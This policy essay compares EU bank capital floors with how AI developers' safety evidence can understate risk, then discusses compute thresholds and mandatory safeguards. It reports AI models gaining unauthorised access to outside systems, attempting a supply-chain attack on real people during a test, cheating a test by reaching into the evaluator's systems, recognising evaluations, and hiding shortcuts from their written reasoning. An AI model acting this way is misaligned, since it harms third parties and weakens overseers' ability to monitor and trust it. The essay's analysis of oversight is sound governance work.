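The European Commission asked in a 2026 consultation whether to change the floor, including its 72.5% level. The European Banking Federation wanted longer exemptions, a floor that applied only to whole banking groups, and a calibration more sensitive to risk. It also supported a lower percentage, though less strongly. The European Central Bank's supervisors warned governments against reducing capital requirements to make banks more competitive.

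In June, European regulators rejected banks' calls for major changes to capital requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations* (2026). But in July, the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) promised "clear proposals" on the floor and its exemptions for unrated companies and mortgages. Berrigan (2026), the Commission's director-general for financial services, expected to deliver legislation in the first quarter of 2027.

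*French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that France's supervisor was pushing for permanent relief from the output floor and that its Finnish and Dutch counterparts were resisting. In November, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the European Banking Authority, which helps write the EU's banking rules, aimed to give its advice on future revisions before the end of the year.

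The floor could become much weaker even if the 72.5% stays the same, because it is a percentage of the standardised figure and falls when standardised weights are lowered. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compared several options for reform and found that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. Making the relief permanent is also easier to defend in public than cutting the 72.5%, since it only continues a rule that banks already use.

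The European floor has so far survived lobbying at its headline level of 72.5%, but the date when it takes full effect has moved from 2027 to 2030, and some of the exemptions may last until 2036. The pandemic explains only one year of that delay. Arnal and Lannoo want the EU to reject any change that would undermine the floor's purpose as a backstop, and to deal with genuine problems separately, for example by removing capital requirements that cover the same risk twice. They warn that a series of small changes, each reasonable on its own, could gradually erode the floor.

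There is still little evidence about the effects of the full floor. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in about 80% of its member jurisdictions, including some where it was still at an early step. Most estimates of its effects are projections. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* gives the committee's estimate of the combined effect of the final Basel III reforms on 84 large international banks, using data from the end of 2024. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, projected that the full floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average increase of 8%. At the basic 8% capital requirement, the banks would need about €40 billion more capital.

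Alexander (2026) reported in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* on 1 December that a deputy head of the French supervisor thought repairs to banks' models had already dealt with the variation in risk-weighted assets. But large differences between banks remained after the European Central Bank's review. Even if the repairs had made the models agree, their figures could all still be too low. The floor affects a bank only if its own figure is less than 72.5% of the standardised one, and the projected €500 billion suggests that many banks will be in that position. Either the regulator's weights are too high for those banks or the banks' own figures are still too low, and it may take another serious recession to find out which.

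## How a developer's evidence can understate risk

An AI developer has some of the same incentives as a bank. If its tests show little danger, it can release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards. Researchers found the German banks' errors by comparing the banks' estimates with one another and with later defaults. Nobody can yet run that check on AI developers, because outsiders rarely test a model as thoroughly as the company that built it, and there have been no AI catastrophes to compare with the forecasts. The evidence so far shows where developers have discretion and, in a few cases, how they used it.

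### Gaming, motivated judgement and honest error

*Gaming* means choosing methods, data or disclosures so that reported risk falls while real risk does not. For example, a developer could run a hacking test in five ways and put only the lowest score in the safety case. A reviewer could find the other four scores in the company's records, but not from the safety case alone.

Motivated judgement can occur in good faith. A team that hopes its model is harmless will tend to check an alarming result more carefully than a reassuring one. Leveson has this worry about safety cases. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the danger line, so a fair test is equally likely to put it above or below. The team accepts any result below the line. If a result is above it, the team looks for and finds a fault in the test, as most tests have some, and runs an improved version, for up to four tests in all.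 If the results are independent, the chance of getting one below the line is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

Every fix the team made to the test may have been a real improvement. But a reviewer would notice that nearly all of these reasonable decisions lowered the apparent risk, and that the team found faults only in tests with worrying results. The team could avoid most of this problem by writing down beforehand how it will run the test and which result would count as crossing the risk threshold.

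Honest errors should sometimes overstate risk and sometimes understate it, and a company that finds one has no reason to hide it beyond embarrassment. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The first count was too low, which suited the company, but Anthropic found the error itself and published it. Anthropic might have taken much longer to notice the error if METR had not been about to look at the transcripts.

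A reviewer often can't tell which of the three explanations is right, and for public safety it may not matter, because the risk is just as understated in each case. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, because fines may deter gaming but do little about mistakes developers don't know they are making.

### Which harms count

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers, as it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. A model could therefore be extremely good at manipulating voters and still pass every test the framework required.

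OpenAI made these changes openly and gave reasons. The framework is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI thought persuasion did not fit that definition and needed solutions from society as a whole. It also argued that nobody can fully study the nuclear weapons risk without classified information. The revision also made AI self-improvement a separate category.

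OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers manipulation again. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the company's own framework. The law got manipulation back onto the list of risks, but someone still has to work out how to measure it. OpenAI has defined capability levels for cyberattacks but not for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

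### How hard the testers try

A developer can also understate a model's capability by stopping its tests too early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model's scores kept rising as it was allowed to process more text, up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). A company that stopped at a tenth of that budget would have reported a weaker model, even though every figure in its report was accurate. Reviewers should therefore ask how the score changed with effort and whether it was still rising when the testers stopped. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

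A developer's evidence can also understate risk when testing time is short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks are hard to test properly in a short review. The review understated the risk, but haste or honest error explains this better than gaming does, because Anthropic itself described the failure.

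There is no known case from 2025 or 2026 of a frontier developer deliberately testing a model weakly to keep it below a threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because weak testing would be one of the hardest kinds of gaming to detect. The company would never have run the stronger test, so its records would contain no suppressed result.

### Where the danger line goes

Many thresholds compare a model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can make a large difference. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 30% over the last. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one would never report an increase of more than 30%, but after five models the chance would be 3.7 times as high. A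 fixed baseline captures the total increase, and OpenAI chose one even though a moving baseline would have made its models look safer.

The framework is much vaguer about safeguards, which have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but argues that it isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's internal advisers may also consider the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, which partly brings back the moving baseline.

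Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A changed threshold is not necessarily laxer, and Anthropic announced the changes near the start of the report. But a developer usually knows roughly how its models perform when it changes a threshold, so a reviewer should ask whether the model would have crossed the old one.

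The same threshold for AI research was still contested in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed how Anthropic had applied it to its newest models, under a heading that accused the company of gaslighting its readers. Anthropic had published enough for an outsider to challenge its judgment, which is an advantage of writing thresholds down.

### Which results readers see

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports a model's tests and limitations. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A Google spokesperson replied that the model had gone through testing before release. Google later published a model card.

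During the delay, people were already using the model, and outsiders had to take the company's word that the results were good. The delay doesn't show that the missing results were bad. A late report is relatively easy to notice, but if a developer publishes a long report on time and leaves out one unfavourable test, readers have no obvious gap to ask about.

Some omissions are justified. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help an attacker. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact results for safety reasons or to protect its intellectual property. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, so the company would have little reason to withhold anything from it.

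### When the framework itself changes

A developer can revise a framework it wrote itself. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

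A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing dangerous requests if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. But suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocks 40%. OpenAI could then weaken its filter to block only 50% and still be the more protective of the two. It would have to argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, but OpenAI itself would judge that argument. If every careful company had such a clause, the least careful company at the frontier could end up setting the standard for all of them, whereas a fixed backstop would stay the same whatever competitors did.

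The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 had a different cause. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

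A company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to constrain a model can tailor them to that model. OpenAI's actions that month show little sign of this. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and set stricter security requirements. Its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. But some Astra training that met the new requirements continued. Whether OpenAI fully observed the old rule therefore depends on whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI again judged for itself. The best check on the new framework will be to apply both the old and new versions to Astra and see whether they require the same things.

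Who applies the framework also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute over OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

### When the model recognises the test

A developer could run every test honestly, report every result and still understate the risk, because an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Banks don't have this problem with loans, because studying a loan doesn't make it less likely to default.

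AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how those choices changed. Without that information, readers know that the results may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

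The error could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. The developer would measure a rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%, which is about a seventh of the 10% rate in real use. Running thousands more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

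Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test with internet access, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

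Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is good advice, partly because developers may otherwise be biased towards dismissing unwelcome results. A developer that dismisses bad behaviour because the model suspected a test should dismiss good behaviour for the same reason, which would leave it with very little evidence.

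### Google's training error

Developers often try to learn why a model did something by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Training can easily make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to its written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

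Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the model's answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

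Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and mentioned 89 of them. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and mentioned 80. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen cheating fall by about a tenth when it had risen by 26%.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. Google reported the mistake itself, as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The error was clearly honest, but a reviewer would probably have missed it, because the safety case would have contained real transcripts of a model that appeared to be improving.

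The problem may get worse even if developers avoid this mistake. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found in AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Evidence against gaming

Much of what outsiders know about these weaknesses comes from the developers. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. OpenAI sacrificed more over Astra, disclosing the danger before it had proof that the model had reached the threshold and then delaying training on models it wanted to sell.

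Developers also let outside evaluators test their models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested a pre-release model for signs that it would sabotage safety research. AISI also publishes results that companies might prefer to keep quiet. In one cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model trying to cheat ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts.

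These disclosures are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers routinely hide bad news, but developers could still game their evidence more selectively. AISI had already published its own account of the Mythos 5 incident in August, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret. A company can also benefit from telling customers that its model is exceptionally good at hacking. And developers still decide whether to submit their models to AISI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without doing so.

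Outside measurement is more useful when it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. For example, outside testers could run the same tests on every company's released models, and a regulator could then compare the models directly. To show that a developer had understated a risk, the regulator would also need to compare the results with the developer's own figure for the same behaviour. A model might also behave better because it recognises the tests, which could partly explain a low rate of cheating.

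Having the incentive and opportunity to game safety evidence does not prove that developers do so. The case against the banks depended on a pattern in their estimates that honest mistakes could not easily explain, and nobody has found such a pattern among AI developers. Researchers could look for one by comparing developers' results with those of outside testers who used the same model, tools and budget. If developers are deliberately lowering their models' scores, the gap should be widest for models close to a threshold, where a slightly lower score makes the most difference, just as banks short of capital reported the lowest risks. Such a study would need results for many models, including some that companies have not published.

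## Compute thresholds

A regulator that doubts a developer's test results can look instead at how much computation was used to train the model. That amount does not depend on how good the tests are or whether the model can detect that it is being tested. The European Union and California already use this measure to decide which models their laws cover.

### Counting the operations

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division in the number format that computers use for decimals. *Training compute is* the total number of these operations in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

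The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

To process one token, the model uses each of its parameters, or weights, in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

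6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of this size, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, so the training run in the example would have cost about $25 million, excluding staff and experiments.

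For *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the smaller number, which is below the EU's threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ using the larger one, which is well above it. The chips performed roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also the figure in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

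### Triggers and ceilings

A compute threshold can be a *trigger*, which gives developers further duties once a model crosses it, or a *ceiling*, which forbids anyone to train a model above it. The main thresholds that governments have adopted are all triggers:

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10²³ | The model probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video |
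| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model |
| US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government |

The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the lowest of these thresholds also covers some specialised systems that their makers may not consider general-purpose.

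Compute ceilings have been proposed but not adopted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pausing development at compute thresholds, because tests of dangerous capabilities cannot reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model would use 36 times that much compute.

A compute ceiling is a fixed backstop because it applies regardless of the developer's evidence. A trigger is not a backstop by itself, because crossing a threshold doesn't make a model safer. If the law requires every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP to write a safety case, what happens to the model depends on that safety case. If the law instead requires all of them to protect their models' weights, with no exemptions, that duty is a backstop, and the threshold only determines which developers it covers.

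In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the extra duties no longer apply if the Commission agrees. Most thresholds in force are therefore not backstops in the full sense. A compute trigger is closer to a rule about which banks need a supervisor's attention than to the output floor in banking regulation.

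### The early arguments

Heim and Koessler, then both at GovAI, made the case for compute thresholds in 2024. Compute is one of the few things a regulator can measure early enough to identify which models deserve attention before they are built. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin. A law can therefore use a compute threshold to require strong security from the first day of training, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested.

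Compute is also hard to manipulate or hide. A developer can get a low score on a hacking test without making its model any worse at hacking, but if it cuts compute and changes nothing else, it gets a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that governments can detect large collections of chips and restrict access to them, partly because so few companies make them.

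The weak point of compute thresholds is the connection between compute and risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, a model that predicts text better is usually more capable, and a more capable model is usually more dangerous. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

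Heim and Koessler accept this and want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to find the models that need closer study. They would allow some precautionary safeguards for models above the threshold, but would let a developer drop these safeguards if later evidence showed they were unnecessary. Their position rules out most fixed backstops based on compute alone, though they make an exception for a threshold high enough to affect only a few rich companies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises against using compute to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable.

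Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Her main evidence was the progress of small models. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion.

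These comparisons are weaker than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training a 176-billion-parameter model on about 680 billion tokens. Some small models improved partly because developers trained them for much longer, which a compute threshold counts, and partly because of better data and training methods, which it doesn't.

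Hooker's criticism of the US threshold for biological models is more convincing. One model had already exceeded the threshold of 10²³ operations by a factor of six without any clear increase in risk. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data.

Hooker and her opponents agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that regulators should add other measures. They disagree about whether a compute threshold is worth having in the meantime. It probably is when crossing it requires little of the developer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of registration, which is a small burden for the developer of a harmless model and alerts the government to a dangerous one. A threshold is much harder to defend as a ceiling, because a harmless model that exceeded it would be lost altogether.

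### What has happened since

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and performs better when given more time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat o1 as a turning point. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even the EU's compute threshold.

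Better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for a given capability. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, did at least as well on most public tests with less than a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At that pace, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. One pair of models is weak evidence for a trend, but a later pair shows a similar drop. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than xAI's Grok-3, released that February, and used about a seventh of the compute (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 4.6 × 10²⁶).

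If that estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's best public model at the time, was below California's threshold. But Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put GPT-5 above the threshold. Developers know the true figures but often don't publish them, so a regulator needs the power to demand them or to ask the company that supplied the chips.

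*Distillation* weakens the link further. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to generate training data, then trains a smaller "student" on it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this uses about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those, takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold, unless the count also includes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the teacher. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute for generating synthetic data. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still fall below 10²⁵. The EU can, however, use other evidence, such as benchmarks, to classify the student as having "high-impact capabilities",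 which brings it under the rules for systemic risk.

A developer can also start from a model that somebody else has released. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company that removes a model's safeguards or teaches it virology may therefore use very little training compute.

Heavy computation after the main training run is a bigger problem. Some of it is reinforcement learning, which regulators can choose to count. Heim and Koessler advised against counting it, partly because later training then added only about 1% to the total in most cases. That advice is now outdated. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share at 10 to 20% by mid-2025, and many expected it to grow.

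No law counts the computation a model does while people are using it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per question. But newer models can use a great deal. AISI found that Mythos Preview's hacking scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

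A regulator could add this computation to the training total, but the result would depend on how people use the model, which the developer cannot know when training starts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests a second, lower training threshold to cover some smaller systems. This would include more of the models that warrant regulation, but also many others.

Developers can also divide work between models. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total without any of them crossing the EU's threshold. Hooker complained that no rule explained whether to count one model or the whole system. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large one. They also describe a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons working with a much weaker model that has such knowledge,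 though each might be fairly safe alone.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several of these techniques and still supports thresholds, because they are an easy way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. This is a good reason to keep a threshold as a filter, but not to assume that models below it are safe.

### How many models cross the lines

Some capable models fall below the thresholds, while many less remarkable ones exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ as of April 2025. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be.

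Kumar and Manning projected that by the end of 2028 there would be about 165 models above the EU's threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above California's (45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of these models would fall under neither law because their developers release them only in other countries. Both projections assume that developers will keep training ever larger models, but GPT-5 suggests that a company can sometimes make progress without doing so.

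Even if the projections are somewhat high, a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to spread its attention over many more models, most of them well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would reduce the work, but would exempt new models that are more capable than those the regulator worried about when it set the threshold. Heim and Koessler think a regulator could reasonably lower the threshold because algorithms have improved, or raise it because of evidence that the covered models are harmless.

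### Other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their illustrative trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The trigger applies whether the money went to one huge model or hundreds of small ones. Such a law could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm.

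A company could try to avoid this trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already prevent similar evasion by treating companies under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, a regulator would probably notice. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, also counts AI spending regardless of how a company records it. As introduced in July 2026, the bill set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ for its basic duties and added further duties for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

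A spending threshold works less well against dangerous models that are cheap to build. If a company can distil a model with serious biological capabilities for $20 million, a $1 billion threshold won't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. But they expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

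A trigger based on tested capability, such as completing a certain set of hacking tasks, would be much closer to the actual danger. But nobody would know whether the law applied until training was well under way, and the evidence would often come from the developer. Weak testing could then leave a model outside the law's scope, so its developer would never have to write a safety case. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Outside testers could reduce both problems if they had enough access, but they would have to write harder tests as models passed the old ones.

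Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically as new models are trained. Kumar and Manning found that covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would bring in a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker prefers to rank each year's models on several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Either method would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model doesn't become safer because somebody else has trained a larger one. Under the first method, if the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and four times that next year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is covered this year, while an identical one released next year is exempt.

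| Trigger | How a developer could avoid it | Who would update it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distil a larger model, or rely on computation after training | A regulator or legislature, often |
| Company spending | Move spending to affiliates, or build cheaply | A legislature or regulator, occasionally |
| Tested capability | Test weakly, or not at all | A testing body, whenever models outgrow the tests |
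| Closeness to the largest run | Stay just below the moving line | Nobody, but the regulator has to know the size of the largest run |

How well combined triggers work depends on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, so the bill would not have covered a model just over the compute threshold. As chips improved, the bill would have exempted even larger models. Covering models that meet either test leaves fewer loopholes but includes more harmless models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with one for compute cost or revenue.

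The EU has the most flexible approach. A model can come under the stricter rules by crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or because the Commission designates it based on factors such as its capabilities, training data and number of users. Designation is the best available way to cover distilled models and small reasoning models, because it doesn't require them to cross the compute threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, whereas changing California's requires amending the statute.

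A power to update a rule is useful only if officials exercise it. The EU's Joint Research Centre published studies in October 2025 on the compute threshold and on using a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But four months later, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission document had de-prioritised the rules on designation criteria. A developer with a very capable model below the 10²⁵ threshold therefore had little more than the Act's general list of factors for judging whether the stricter rules would apply.

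## Mandatory safeguards and limits on deployment

A trigger determines which models a law covers, but the law must also specify what their developers have to do. Legislators can impose fixed requirements at almost any point in a model's life, from securing the training run to limiting the number of customers in the first month. Companies already have their own versions of some of these requirements, and METR lists weight security and deployment safeguards among the common elements of their safety policies. But companies can drop these measures unless the law requires them.

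| Requirement | Risk it addresses | How an inspector can check | How a developer could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum security for weights | Criminals or a foreign state steal the model | Hire skilled attackers to attempt a theft | Protect the main data centre and neglect copies elsewhere |
| Misuse filter | Users get help with weapons or cyberattacks | Have experts try to get past it | Install a filter that blocks only obvious requests |
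| Staged or restricted release | An unforeseen harm reaches millions of people before anyone notices | Compare customer records with the limit | Vet customers with a tick-box form, or let them resell access |
| Waiting period before internal use | A flawed model helps to build its successors | Read the logs of what staff used the model for | Describe the research as something else |
| Conditions on open weights | The developer publishes a dangerous model and can't take it back | Test the model before release with its safeguards removed | Test only the version that still refuses |
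| Automatic stop | Staff react too slowly to an alarm or ignore it | Run a drill without warning | Set the alarm so high that it never sounds |
| Cap on the pace of capability growth | Models improve faster than safeguards | Track an agreed measure of capability | Improve abilities that the measure misses |

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their claim is more convincing for some rows of the table than for others. An auditor can count a model's customers but may have to argue with the company about the purpose of a piece of research.

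### Security and filters

A security rule can set a specific limit on how fast data leaves the computers that hold a model's weights. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them over the network, and someone might detect the theft in that time. At 100 megabytes a second, the theft would take a little over two hours. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need more than two days under the stricter limit.

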